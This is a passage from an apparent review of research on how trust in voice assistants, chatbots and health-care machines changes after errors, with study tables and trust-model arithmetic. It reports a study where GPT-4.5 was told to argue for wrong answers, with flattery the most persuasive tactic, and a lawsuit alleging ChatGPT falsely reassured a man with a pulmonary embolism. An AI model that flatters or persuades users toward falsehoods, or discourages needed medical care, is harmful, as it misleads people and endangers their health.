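| Willingness to rely | 6.10 | 4.35 | 4.71 | 4.34 |
| Benevolence | 5.39 | 5.22 | 3.36 | 4.54 |

Competence ratings fell about equally for the person and the robot. Participants were at first much more willing to rely on the person, but after the mistake they were equally willing to rely on either. The robot's benevolence rating rose, perhaps because it had admitted the mistake before participants filled in the questionnaire. Excluding benevolence, the average fall was about 1.9 points for the person and 1.1 for the robot. The result is still evidence against the schema, but weaker than the overall scores suggest. The sample was also small and came from the researcher's extended social network, and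 the researcher's sister and friends played the human teammate.

### Machines that seem human

Making a machine seem more human may slow the loss of trust. In three experiments reported in *Almost Human*, de Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016) gave people advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and gradually made it less reliable. In one task, participants guessed the next number in a sequence and then received the adviser's suggestion. Trust fell less when the adviser was more human-like, especially when people were less certain of the answer. When the advisers also tried to repair trust in a human-like way, the differences between them largely disappeared.

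In a later replication, *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents* (2024), 60 people guessed the meanings of foreign words with help from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. The helpers' accuracy fell in stages from 100% to zero. Trust declined differently across the four, but there was little evidence that trust in any of them was resilient. A human-like manner may therefore help preserve trust only in some tasks.

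### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in initial trust. The business-school participants began with more confidence in the model than in themselves, and seeing its errors removed that difference. In Delft, participants trusted the person more at first, but no longer did after the person made errors. In both cases, an error reduced trust more when it was made by the party that was initially trusted more. Similarly, in the updating model described earlier, trust falls after a failure in proportion to its previous level, if the person judging has had equal experience of both parties.

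Starting levels of trust can't explain everything. In Delft, they would make the fall about a quarter to a third larger for the person than for the robot, but the overall fall was nearly four times as large. In Berlin, the colleague started ahead and stayed ahead. The choice of human probably matters, since the Berlin participants had an experienced colleague, while Dietvorst and colleagues compared a model with people who had no particular expertise.

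Physical presence is another possible reason, but none of these experiments isolates it. The robots in Delft and in the trust game were in the room with participants, while the statistical model appeared only as numbers on a screen. In the trust game the human partner sat in a different room, so people may have lent more to the robot because it was nearby, moving and talking. The Berlin advisers had no physical presence, and the machines' errors did no extra damage there.

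People's ratings can also differ from their actions. Participants in the trust game rated both partners alike but lent them different amounts. In the Berlin loan task, people reported trusting the colleague more but followed all three advisers to a similar degree. They also preferred a machine to a human when asked who should assess their own loan application, perhaps because they expected the machine to be less biased.

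The results also depend on how people can respond to the advice. Dietvorst and colleagues made people choose one forecaster, so a small loss of confidence could reverse the decision. In many advice experiments, people can instead move their own answer partway towards the advice. *Does algorithm aversion occur in advice taking?* reports that most such experiments find either no difference or a preference for algorithms. In its own experiment, which was designed to give algorithm aversion the best chance of appearing, people still preferred the algorithm's advice.

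Finally, people may forgive an error more easily if they expect whoever made it to learn from it. Participants in the forecasting studies rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes. Across seven experiments, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that people avoided algorithms that had erred because they assumed, often wrongly, that algorithms can't learn. Pointing out that an algorithm could learn reduced the avoidance. The Berlin results suggest that describing an AI in general terms as a learning system may not have the same effect, perhaps because this gives people no assurance that the AI won't repeat the particular mistake.

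People can also explain the same kind of mistake differently depending on whether they think a machine or a person made it. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), a study of computer science students and their tutors, one student attributed an AI's grading mistake to its limited memory, while another attributed a grading mistake to ordinary human fallibility. But the students rated the feedback similarly whether they believed the tutor was human or AI.

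### Comparing one machine with another

People don't consistently judge machines' errors more harshly than people's, so there is no fixed "machine penalty" that could be larger for health-care machines. Two machines can still lose different amounts of trust because people expected different things of them.

Suppose someone's trust is 0.90 in a heart monitor and 0.60 in a voice assistant. She has had the same amount of experience with each (S + F = 10), and she gives failures and successes equal weight. One false output lowers her trust in the monitor to 0.82 and in the assistant to 0.55. The drop is 1.5 times as large for the monitor, and her trust takes nine correct outputs to recover, compared with two for the assistant. An experimenter who looked only at the size of the drop and the recovery time might conclude that she judges health-care machines more severely, although she applied the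 same rule to both.

Health-care machines won't always start with higher trust. According to MIT Sloan's summary of a 2025 meta-analysis of more than 160 studies, people prefer AI to humans when they think it is more capable and the task doesn't call for a personal approach. A patient might think a program is very good at reading scans but still want someone who knows her to choose the treatment. Researchers who compare machines therefore need to measure trust both before and after the error.

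Comparisons of two machines also need to use equally serious errors on similar tasks. In Berlin, the wrong recommendation lowered trust in the X-ray and chemical plant tasks but had no clear effect in the loan task. That could be because health and public safety seem riskier than money, but the first two tasks also involved judging images, while the loan task involved reading about applicants. The difference was small, and it isn't specific to medicine, since trust also fell in the chemical plant task. The participants also weren't patients, so these experiments can't show whether people would forgive a doctor more readily than a medical AI when their own health was at stake.

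## What happens to trust when a digital assistant is wrong?

Digital assistants fail in many small ways. A voice assistant may fail to respond when called, mishear a name or play the wrong song, and a chatbot may make up an answer. Some of these failures damage trust and others hardly affect it, depending largely on whether the user notices and who seems to be at fault.

### Which failures cost trust

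*A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures* (Baughan, Mercurio and colleagues, 2023) draws on 199 failures collected from 107 people who used voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa at least once a week. It sorts the failures by where the exchange broke down. In an attention failure, the assistant wakes at the wrong moment or not at all. In a perception failure, it doesn't capture the request properly. In an understanding failure, it captures the right words but misinterprets what the person meant. In a response failure, it understands the request but does nothing or gives false information. One person asked when a Taco Bell closed, was told 1am, and drove there to find that it had closed at 11:30pm.

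The researchers divided these four types into 12 specific failures. They then asked 268 regular users to imagine an example of each, made by an assistant they had used before. After each example, participants rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were in the assistant's ability to respond accurately, its benevolence (whether its design served its users' commands) and its integrity (whether it would avoid harming them). The average ratings for ability and benevolence were:

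| What the assistant did | Ability | Benevolence |
|---|---|---|
| Took an ambiguous request the wrong way | 62.6 | 67.9 |
| Switched on when nobody had called it | 57.9 | 64.2 |
| Woke up too late to be useful | 49.3 | 55.6 |
| Lost the request in background noise | 49.2 | 57.9 |
| Cut the user off | 48.7 | 58.1 |
| Failed to understand the request | 45.3 | 52.5 |
| Gave false information | 44.0 | 54.3 |
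| Heard the request but did nothing | 43.2 | 50.7 |
| Did something other than what the user meant | 42.4 | 52.9 |
| Misheard a word | 42.3 | 51.0 |
| Ignored the phrase that should wake it | 41.2 | 47.1 |
| Went on listening after the user had finished | 38.5 | 47.0 |

People were most forgiving when their request was ambiguous, and they tended to blame themselves for these failures. For example, someone asked the age of a fighter called Johnny Walker and was told when a whisky company was founded. Users were irritated when an assistant switched itself on, but this didn't stop them from doing what they wanted.

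In the two failures at the bottom of the table, the assistant gives no answer rather than a false one. Baughan and colleagues think these failures ranked low because they waste the user's time. False information ranked last on only one measure, integrity, where it averaged 53.6. This makes sense, because a wrong closing time can send someone across town, while an unresponsive speaker only makes them turn off the lights by hand.

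These ratings rank the failures but don't show how much each one reduced trust, because participants gave no rating before the failure. Participants also knew that the assistant had failed, whereas someone at home might never find out that an answer was wrong.

Zhang and Lee (2024), in *Sorry, I Don't Understand …*, studied real errors by Siri. Between October 2018 and April 2019, 163 American students each made 15 requests. Half the students had functional tasks, such as checking the weather or working out a tip, and half had social ones, such as asking Siri whether it slept. Siri got 9.1% of the functional requests wrong but only 0.7% of the social ones. Even so, trust was higher after the functional tasks, at 80.5 against 73.4 on a scale from 25 to 125. The researchers suggest this was because students were more used to asking Siri for information than chatting with it.

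Among the students with functional tasks, those who encountered more errors trusted Siri less (a correlation of −0.33 after controlling for their experience with it). Lower trust was also associated with answers that were relevant but wrong, such as $98.60 for a 20% tip on $437 (the right answer is $87.40). Irrelevant answers and failures to understand weren't significantly correlated with trust, perhaps because students blamed background noise or their own wording. But there were only 39 of these errors, compared with 70 relevant but wrong answers, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers also didn't control which students encountered errors, so the correlations don't prove that the errors lowered trust.

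In the imagined failures, by contrast, not understanding a request hurt ratings of ability about as much as giving false information. The settings may explain the difference. A student in a laboratory copied down Siri's reply and went on to the next task, so a failure to understand had no consequences for the student. At home, the user has to ask again or do the job by hand.

### Wrong answers from chatbots

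These voice-assistant results predate the way many people now use assistants. According to Pew Research Center (2026), about half of American adults use AI chatbots, roughly a quarter of them every day, while about a third have a smart speaker. Typing a question mostly removes the risk of mishearing, so the most important failure is a wrong answer that looks right. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that AI tools may be inventing less than they used to, but that their remaining errors are written in polished, confident language and users miss them. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people became worse at recognising chatbots' errors as the answers became more plausible and fluent.

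What if a chatbot is wrong every time? Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students discuss five reasoning questions with GPT-4.5, a language model that OpenAI has since retired. In one experiment, the researchers instructed the model to argue for the right answer in all of the first four conversations, or for the wrong answer in all of them. Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation and others didn't. In the fifth conversation, the model always argued against a correct answer that the student had been very sure of. The share of students it talked out of that answer was:

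| | Model had been right four times | Model had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not learn them | 38% | 48% |

Students who learned the correct answers became much less willing to follow a model that kept getting them wrong. Among students who didn't learn the answers, the model's record made no significant difference. In a similar experiment without feedback, students who had heard four wrong answers suspected the model of being wrong more often than students who had heard four right ones did. But on a final question they were unsure about, they followed the model about as often as the other group did (89% against 90%).

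The students relied heavily on the model from the first conversation, and their reliance fell only when they saw evidence of errors. Even after being wrong four times in a row, the model persuaded 61% of students on a question they were unsure about. These students could tell that the model was unreliable but not why. Someone had told it to mislead them, but they thought it about equally likely that it was making mistakes. So people who catch a chatbot in repeated errors may not decide whether they are seeing an ability violation or an integrity violation.

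Ordinary chatbots aren't instructed to argue for falsehoods, and they are right much more often. Surveys of everyday use suggest that people react more mildly to their errors. In the German and Swiss survey described earlier, Ryser and colleagues found that about half of users reported unchanged trust, 20% a minor fall and 31% a significant one. Some had gone back to ordinary web searches, and one had become suspicious of ChatGPT without using it any less. CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026) describes much the same attitude among people who get news from chatbots, who know that the answers are imperfect but keep asking questions.

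### A friend or a servant

An assistant's manner might also affect how people take its errors. Mou, Ye and Ma (2026), in *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots*, tested this with 132 students in Shanghai, most of them studying medicine. In each of seven rounds, a chatbot called Tobi recommended a digital artwork, and the student decided how many of 100 virtual coins to invest. Tobi was actually a research assistant in a nearby room, typing from a script. The researchers made the investments lose money in rounds 4 and 6. Tobi behaved like a friend to about half the students, using casual language and treating them as equals, and like a servant to the others, calling them "master".

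Students chose their investment before they saw the result, so a loss could affect only how much they invested in the next round. After the loss in round 4, the average investment fell from 76 coins to 71, then rose to 74 in round 6. After the second loss, it rose to 79, probably because some students invested all their coins in the last round.

The students also rated their trust in Tobi from 0 to 10 after each result. Their ratings fell from 8.2 to 6.2 after the first loss, recovered to 7.3 after one good round, and fell to 5.5 after the second loss. When rated trust fell by about a quarter, the coins invested fell by only about 7%.

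After the first loss, rated trust fell by 1.5 points for the friend and by 2.6 for the servant. Mou and colleagues had predicted a larger drop for the friend, because a friend's failure would feel like a betrayal. They conclude that friendship acts as a buffer, and suggest that people expect a servant to be competent but allow a friend some imperfection.

Participants' investments give less support to this idea. They invested more coins with the friend before anything went wrong, with 76 against 66 in round 1 and 82 against 69 in round 2. From round 3 onwards, the two groups' investments didn't differ significantly. Neither did the drop after the first loss or the recovery that followed, although Mou and colleagues cite stable investments as evidence of the buffer. In this experiment, a friendly manner softened what people said about the first loss but had no clear effect on how much they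 invested afterwards.

Coins are an imperfect measure of trust because the five best players had a chance of a bonus and a post as campus ambassador. A prize for finishing near the top encourages students to bet boldly, whatever they think of the adviser.

Friendliness doesn't always help, either. In the Siri experiment, students with functional tasks rated Siri as less reliable when its replies were friendlier, while those with social tasks rated it as more reliable. Where friendliness does help, it may do so by making people less critical. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that Penn State researchers found people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". In the conversations with GPT-4.5, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with changing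 someone's answer. The Shanghai students knew when they had lost money, but people who aren't told about a friendly chatbot's errors could keep trusting it when they shouldn't.

### Why everyday use may soften a violation

Most everyday errors do little harm, which may limit the damage to trust. In the German and Swiss survey, 11% of participants said they deliberately adjusted their trust to the situation. One trusted ChatGPT completely "if it's ok to be wrong", but only 70–80% when the answer had to be correct. After the imagined voice-assistant failures, participants rated their trust in the assistant at 3.3 out of 5 for playing a song, 2.3 for texting a colleague and 1.6 for transferring money. These ratings fit the idea that trust depends on the possible harm, but people may distrust an assistant with their money even if it has never failed. None of these experiments compared a harmless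 error with a harmful one by the same assistant, so it remains an inference that people lose less trust after minor errors. Nor would this apply when someone asks a general assistant about their health, because an error there could do serious harm.

Users can also check many everyday outputs immediately. For example, they can hear when the wrong song is playing. Quick checking limits the harm, but it probably doesn't protect trust in a machine that is often wrong. Students stopped following the unreliable GPT-4.5 only when they learned the correct answers, and the Penn State researchers found that verification tools made users more sceptical. Checking lets people count successes and failures accurately, which raises trust in a reliable assistant and lowers it in an unreliable one. But many people check only some of the time. Of the German and Swiss users, 38% said they always verified ChatGPT's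 output, 51% sometimes and 11% never, and some of those who claimed to check everything also admitted to accepting its summaries uncritically.

When people use an assistant often, they also see it succeed often, which can restore their trust before the next error. Siri gave about ten right answers to functional requests for every wrong one. In the updating model's first example, trust would usually recover between errors at that rate if failures and successes counted equally, but not if a failure counted four times as much as a success.

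That is arithmetic, but there is also some direct evidence. In the Shanghai study, rated trust fell after the first loss, and one good round reversed more than half of that fall. One voice-assistant user told Baughan and colleagues that a weather request had failed but worked a moment later, and that they still trusted the assistant "to a very high degree".

### Dropping one task

People can also stop using an assistant for the task it got wrong and keep it for everything else. Baughan and colleagues heard this repeatedly in interviews with 12 users. One, whose assistant sometimes brought up the wrong contact, went back to finding contacts manually for a while, then tried the assistant again when walking to the car with keys in one hand. Another rarely dictated text messages any more because the assistant kept leaving out words. A third stopped asking the assistant to help find a particular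 sweater but still used it to shop for groceries.

Users often kept using the assistant for tasks they considered simple, such as playing music, while they rebuilt trust in it for harder ones. Sometimes they distrusted only certain requests within a task. One user, whose assistant couldn't recognise the name of the duo 100 gecs, spelled it out and kept using the assistant for music, but remained wary of asking for certain musicians. Another, whose assistant had never managed to play songs in Spanish or French, decided that it had "no ability to understand me in a different language". A belief that the assistant can't handle a whole class of requests seems harder to undo than the effect of a single bad result.

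These are people's recollections, and nobody checked them against usage records or measured how long people avoided a task. The interviewees also all used a voice assistant every week, which excluded anyone who had stopped using assistants altogether after a failure. Dropping a single task may therefore be less typical than it appears here.

When a user stops using an assistant for one task, her trust in the assistant as a whole can seem sturdier than it is. Suppose her trust in it for each task equals the share of attempts that succeeded, with 80 successes and 2 failures for music and 4 successes and 2 failures for messages. One more garbled message lowers her trust in the assistant for messages from 0.67 to 0.57, and she may start typing them herself. If she pooled all her experience, the same error would lower her trust only from 0.95 to 0.94. A questionnaire about the assistant in general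 could easily miss the drop in her trust for messages.

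## What happens to trust when a health-care machine is wrong?

A patient usually gets one result from a health-care machine, her own, and often hears it from a doctor who has already decided whether to believe it. Unless she asks someone else, she may find out that it was wrong only when she gets worse. A nurse or radiographer sees the machine's outputs for many patients and can compare each one with their own reading of the case. Clinicians can therefore lose trust in a machine because its advice looks wrong to them, while patients mostly depend on other people to point out its errors.

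### When the doctor and the AI disagree

Patients often first learn that a machine may be wrong when a doctor disagrees with it. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025) asked 1,606 American adults to imagine they had just had a lung cancer screening scan. Some read that a radiologist had found a 7 mm nodule with a 1–2% risk of cancer and recommended another scan in six months. Others read that an AI had also looked at the scan and agreed. The rest read that the radiologist and the AI disagreed. One saw the 7 mm nodule and recommended waiting, while the other saw a 9 mm nodule with a 5–15% risk and recommended more imaging immediately.

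| What participants read | Agreement with radiologist (1–6) | Rating of radiologist (out of 10) | Chose what the radiologist recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone: wait | 4.57 | 7.45 | 63% |
| Radiologist and AI: wait | 4.55 | 7.55 | 63% |
| Radiologist: more imaging now; AI: wait | 4.63 | 7.58 | 64% |
| Radiologist: wait; AI: more imaging now | 4.01 | 6.82 | 48% |

Participants lost confidence in the radiologist only when the radiologist recommended less testing than the AI did. Nobody told them whether the radiologist or the AI was right. If the AI's warning was a false alarm, the radiologist lost participants' confidence by correctly overruling it. A machine's error can therefore damage trust in a person instead of in the machine.

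Madanay and colleagues conclude that radiologists may face no such penalty for recommending more testing than an AI. Their experiment cannot show this, because no group read about a radiologist who recommended immediate imaging without an AI. Many people seem to like immediate imaging, since 37% chose it even when a lone radiologist advised waiting. A lone radiologist who recommended it might therefore have scored well above 4.63. If so, the AI's disagreement did lower the score.

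People's general attitude to treatment also affected how much they agreed with a radiologist who disagreed with the AI. About 40% of participants usually wanted doctors to act and to do everything possible. Compared with people who had no strong leaning, they agreed more with a radiologist who wanted more testing than the AI recommended (by 0.82 points) and less with one who wanted less testing (by 0.47). Participants who usually preferred to avoid treatment agreed less with the radiologist who wanted extra tests, but they didn't agree significantly more with the one who advised waiting, perhaps because few people can relax about a scan once a machine has flagged a 5–15% risk of cancer.

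### Who gets the blame

When a machine's error leads to an injury, patients and the public also decide whom to hold responsible. In *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied reactions to injuries caused by medical care rather than by the patient's disease. In their first experiment, 299 people, nearly all in the United Kingdom, rated how responsible the hospital was for such an injury. The average rating was highest when an AI acted alone (5.80), lower when a doctor and an AI worked together (5.10) and lowest when a doctor acted alone (4.67).

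The second experiment, with 602 people, varied how closely the doctor worked with the AI. The average ratings were:

| Who was involved | Hospital's responsibility | Likelihood of complaining | Likelihood of legal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 5.59 | 5.43 | 4.62 |
| AI, with limited oversight by a doctor | 5.68 | 5.49 | 4.64 |
| AI first, then a doctor who reviewed its output | 5.38 | 5.20 | 4.34 |
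| Doctor who combined the AI's input with their own assessment | 4.87 | 4.65 | 4.09 |
| Doctor alone | 4.82 | 4.43 | 3.72 |

A doctor's involvement softened the reaction only when the doctor had also assessed the patient independently. Having a doctor review the AI's output afterwards made no significant difference. For legal action, even the closest collaboration between doctor and AI didn't differ significantly from the AI acting alone (p = 0.07).

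Participants had good reason to distinguish between these arrangements. A doctor who forms an independent opinion has a real chance of catching a false output, while one who only reviews the machine's answer may accept the error. But the researchers suggest that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative process. If a hospital changes only how it presents AI, and not how doctors use it, patients may be reassured by a safeguard that doesn't exist.

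All three ratings concern the hospital, so they don't show how much people trusted the AI. People can blame a doctor who makes a mistake working alone, but when an AI makes one, the obvious target is the hospital that installed it. Some of the extra blame may therefore have moved from the doctor to the hospital, without anyone judging the AI's error more harshly. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues, 2025) lists a German trial with some more direct evidence about trust. Patients with prostate cancer trusted AI more if a physician controlled it, although that finding isn't about their reactions to errors.

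Yeun Joon Kim, one of the researchers on the hospital study, suggests an explanation in an article by Cambridge Judge Business School, which is that people doubt an AI can diagnose their own particular condition. The same article describes a separate experiment in which people reported the symptoms of a fictional illness. Those who believed they were writing to an AI gave poorer descriptions than those who believed they were writing to a doctor. If an error makes patients trust a medical chatbot less, they may tell it less, which may make its next answer worse. The experiment didn't test that possibility because it didn't measure how people react to a mistake.

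### Do people think only doctors learn?

For their master's thesis, two students at the Norwegian School of Economics ran an experiment comparing how people react to misdiagnoses by an AI and by a general practitioner. In their summary, *No second chance for the machine* (Samell and Spikseth, 2025), they report that people felt more regret when the AI made the misdiagnosis. They conclude that people see human errors, but not machine errors, as forgivable.

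That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The study is a student thesis, its summary doesn't give the size of the difference, and regret isn't the same as lost trust. Most people see a human doctor when they are ill, so someone who chooses an AI and gets a wrong diagnosis may regret the unusual choice, even if she thinks a doctor would have been just as likely to get it wrong. The participants also felt that the AI lacked the benevolence and integrity they associated with a general practitioner, so they didn't view the two equally to begin with.

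People may forgive a doctor more readily because they assume that algorithms can't learn from their mistakes, an assumption Reich and colleagues identified. A doctor who once mistook a heart attack for indigestion will probably be more careful with the next patient who has chest pain, but a program that misreads a scan today may misread the same scan tomorrow. If that's true, the program is more likely than the doctor to repeat a mistake, and it makes sense to lose more trust in the program.

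The Norwegian result doesn't show that this belief explains reactions to a misdiagnosis. Samell and Spikseth themselves point to accountability instead.

The argument works well for a program that never changes, but many do change, and in some respects a machine could learn from a mistake better than a person does. If a developer finds out why its software missed a fracture and corrects the fault, every hospital that installs the update benefits. A doctor who learns from a mistake mostly helps their own patients, and a doctor learns nothing from a misdiagnosis that nobody reports back.

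But a patient can't tell whether this has happened. She doesn't know whether her case reached the developer, or whether the latest version would get it right. An update can also introduce new errors while removing old ones. A general promise that the software "keeps learning" therefore gives her little reason to trust it again. Evidence that the new version handles cases like hers would be a much better reason.

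An update should also make people less sure of what they already know about a machine. In the updating model, suppose a nurse's experience of a monitor gives S = 80 and F = 20, so her trust is 0.80. One more false output, counted as 1, lowers it only to 0.79. After a major update, she might reasonably give her old experience a tenth of its former weight, which leaves S = 8 and F = 2. Her trust is still 0.80, but the same false output now lowers it to 0.73, because the monitor's past successes count for less against a new failure.

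### Health advice without a doctor

People who take medical questions to a chatbot may have no clinician to catch its errors. A Florida pastor who did this is suing OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, over what happened. Yarza Navarro-Schär describes the case in *When the Chatbot Becomes the Doctor*, which was written for the MIT AgeLab and draws on a July 2026 *New York Times* story.

The lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT repeatedly classified his symptoms as harmless, discouraged him from seeing a doctor, and reinforced his decision to stay at home while people around him urged him to go to hospital. Yarza Navarro-Schär reports as fact that the plaintiff entered intensive care on 13 July 2025 with a severe pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lungs. The article mentions no court ruling on his allegations about what ChatGPT told him or whether it caused his delay in seeking care.

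If the allegations are true, the chatbot gave him a series of false outputs, and he still trusted it enough that he did not seek help for several weeks. False reassurance is especially hard for a patient to detect because it tells the patient that no test is necessary, so the error can stay hidden until the illness becomes obvious. A false alarm usually leads to a test that shows nothing is wrong. His worsening symptoms and other people's concern were evidence that the chatbot was wrong, but he could have read the symptoms as part of the harmless condition it had described.

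Many patients would struggle to spot such an error from the answer alone. Yarza Navarro-Schär cites Shekar and colleagues' *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, an experiment in which many people rated AI-generated medical answers at least as trustworthy as physicians' answers.

### Clinicians judge the advice before they know the answer

Clinicians are better placed to notice false outputs, and they notice some of them. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports a pilot study with 59 nurses and nine physicians. Each participant read 21 short descriptions of fictional patients, each with a diagnosis and recommendation generated by a language model. Ten of the recommendations were correct and 11 were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or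 rejected each recommendation, rated it from 1 to 7 for trust, transparency and how likely they were to act on it, and then learned whether it was correct.

The average of the three ratings was about 0.8 points lower for wrong recommendations than for correct ones, even though participants hadn't yet received any feedback on them. Something about the wrong advice must have looked doubtful, though participants still accepted half of it. The researchers didn't randomly assign wrong advice to cases, so part of the gap may come from the cases themselves.

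Whether trust fell as the errors added up depended on which of two series of cases a participant saw. Both series began with four correct recommendations, followed by two wrong ones. In series A, average trust rose from 5.04 to 5.38 over the first four cases, dropped to 3.56 at the first wrong recommendation and was 3.21 at the last case. In series B, it began at 4.80, dropped to 3.54 at the first wrong recommendation and was 4.32 at the last case. After adjusting for whether each recommendation was correct and for other differences, the researchers found that trust fell by about 0.06 points per case in series A, or 1.1 points over the whole series, but they found no decline in series B.

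The sudden drop at the fifth case doesn't show how people respond to learning of an error, because nobody had yet told them that the advice was wrong. The gradual decline in series A is better evidence of how they respond, and it was reasonable, since the machine was wrong more than half the time.

Trust did not decline in series B, which is harder to explain. Series B used different cases and gave participants only 45 seconds for each one. Its participants were also more experienced, as 25 of the 34 had more than ten years' experience, compared with 13 of 34 in series A. Any of these differences could have affected the result. The wording of the questions may also have mattered, because participants rated their trust in each recommendation rather than in the AI as a whole. A nurse who thought the system was poor could still give a high rating to a recommendation she could see was sensible.

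Earlier impressions did seem to carry over somewhat. When a participant's trust in one recommendation was a point higher, trust in the next was about 0.27 points higher. But Choudhury and colleagues caution that this link could arise because some people give higher ratings than others.

Participants trusted the advice less when they thought a case was difficult. In an exploratory analysis, the gap between their ratings of correct and wrong advice was also smaller for difficult cases. This suggests that clinicians are worse at recognising wrong advice in difficult cases, where they most need help, although the sample was small and the researchers treat the result as a hypothesis for later studies.

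### Does clinicians' trust collapse after an error?

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies by Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), makes a stronger claim. It says that studies have documented a "trust collapse" after errors, in which "trust declined significantly even when performance remained within expected bounds". If so, clinicians might abandon good machines over occasional mistakes, which any machine will make. The review cites two studies for this claim, and neither supports it well.

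*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 40 radiographers and 54 radiography students looked for injuries and disease in X-rays of arms and hands. Each participant saw three examinations, chosen at random from a set of 21, and received an AI's diagnosis and a heatmap of the areas that had influenced it. Participants' trust in the AI fell over the course of the study.

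But the AI was right about only 12 of the 21 examinations. Because 12 were normal, a program that labelled every X-ray normal would have done just as well, so participants were right to lose trust in the AI. Rainey and colleagues had deliberately chosen a poorly functioning AI, one that had done well in laboratory tests but badly on X-rays from a hospital. Participants never learned the correct diagnoses, so they must have based their lower trust on something else, such as their own reading of the images or a heatmap that highlighted the wrong place.

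The other study, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, working monitors and a researcher playing the nurse. The doctors treated six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, they chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw what they believed was an AI's recommendation. Four of the six recommendations were safe, and the other two involved extreme overdoses or underdoses.

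The researchers asked the doctors whether they would stop each recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out automatically. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe ones and 29% of the safe ones. They also wanted a second opinion after 57% of the unsafe recommendations and 36% of the safe ones. These answers are about individual recommendations, so they don't show whether an unsafe recommendation made a doctor trust the AI less with the next patient, which is what a collapse in trust would require.

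In both studies, therefore, clinicians reacted to bad advice, mostly sensibly. Testing whether they overreact would take a different experiment, in which a machine that is nearly always right makes a mistake and researchers track trust over many later cases. Existing research is poorly suited to this question. Strong and colleagues found that only 57 of the 140 studies measured trust, and only six of those compared it with how well the machine performed.

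### Robots that wash and feed people

Some robot errors, such as spilling yoghurt on a person, are obvious without medical training. *Do Mistakes Matter?*, the study in which ratings of a bathing robot fell and then largely recovered, tested that robot and a feeding robot. Ten younger adults (median age 26) tried both, and nine older adults (median age 83) tried only the feeding robot. Each robot performed its task nine times for each person. The first three attempts went smoothly, and the researchers scattered three deliberate errors among the other six.

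The bathing robot wiped shaving cream off the person's lower leg. When it made an error, it stopped too early, smeared cream on the mattress or pressed down on the leg until the experimenters halted it. The feeding robot sometimes brought an empty spoon, tilted the spoon so the person couldn't take a bite, dropped food on them or flung it at them.

The younger adults' trust in the feeding robot fell after its first errors and, unlike their trust in the bathing robot, stayed down. The researchers suggest that the bathing errors may have seemed milder, but a robot pressing down on your leg seems at least as alarming as one that sends food flying.

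Chance could also have produced some of the recovery. Each person encountered either two errors in the middle three attempts and one in the last three, or the reverse. With only ten people, the middle attempts could easily have contained more errors, and trust would then have seemed to recover because the robot made fewer mistakes in the last three.

The older adults' ratings of the feeding robot didn't change significantly. Some of them may not have noticed anything wrong, because only four of the nine mentioned an error when asked whether the robot had performed as expected, compared with eight of the nine younger adults. When the older adults discussed whether they would use or buy the robot, 83% of their comments were about things other than its performance, such as the value of having a human caregiver. But the study doesn't establish that older people are more forgiving, because the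 drop in ratings didn't differ significantly between the two age groups.

People who can't feed themselves may judge a robot's errors differently than these volunteers did, because without the robot they may have to wait for a caregiver. The paper cites research by Bhattacharjee and colleagues in which people with motor impairments preferred a feeding robot that made no mistakes, but they would accept errors up to 30% of the time.

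Participants' willingness to buy the robots also didn't match their trust ratings. Only three of nine younger adults said they might buy the bathing robot for an older relative, although their trust ratings for it had recovered. By contrast, 16 of 19 participants would consider buying the feeding robot, including most of the younger adults whose trust in it hadn't recovered. Some people thought that washing someone was too dangerous or too sensitive a job for any robot, and repeated baths without errors might not change their minds.

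## Is the same failure judged differently in a health-care machine and a digital assistant?

Studies of digital assistants have used different errors, people and questions from studies of health-care machines, so comparing their results can't show how much the type of machine matters. A fair test would expose people to the same failure, with the same potential harm, in both kinds of machine and measure their trust before and after. Nobody seems to have run that test, but some researchers have compared health with other fields within a single design, and their results give indirect evidence.

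### Lower trust or a larger fall

After a failure, people may trust a health-care machine less than an assistant because they trusted it less beforehand, or because the failure did more damage. These invented ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, show the difference:

| | Before the failure | After the failure | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| Health monitor that people trusted less from the start | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
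| Health monitor that people judged more harshly | 5.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 |

Both monitors end up at 3.5, a point below the assistant, so a researcher who measured trust only after the failure couldn't tell them apart. The researcher would have to compare how far trust fell. If it fell by different amounts, the effect of the failure depends on the kind of machine, which statisticians call an interaction.

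A user can also judge one machine's failure more harshly even when her trust in both machines falls equally, because in the updating model the same failure lowers trust more when trust starts higher. Suppose her trust is 0.70 in an assistant and 0.50 in a monitor, with S + F = 10 for each. A failure with a weight of 1 lowers her trust in the assistant by 0.064 but her trust in the monitor by only 0.045. For her trust in the monitor to fall by 0.064 as well, she would have to give its failure a weight of about 1.5.

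### Sixteen stories about machines

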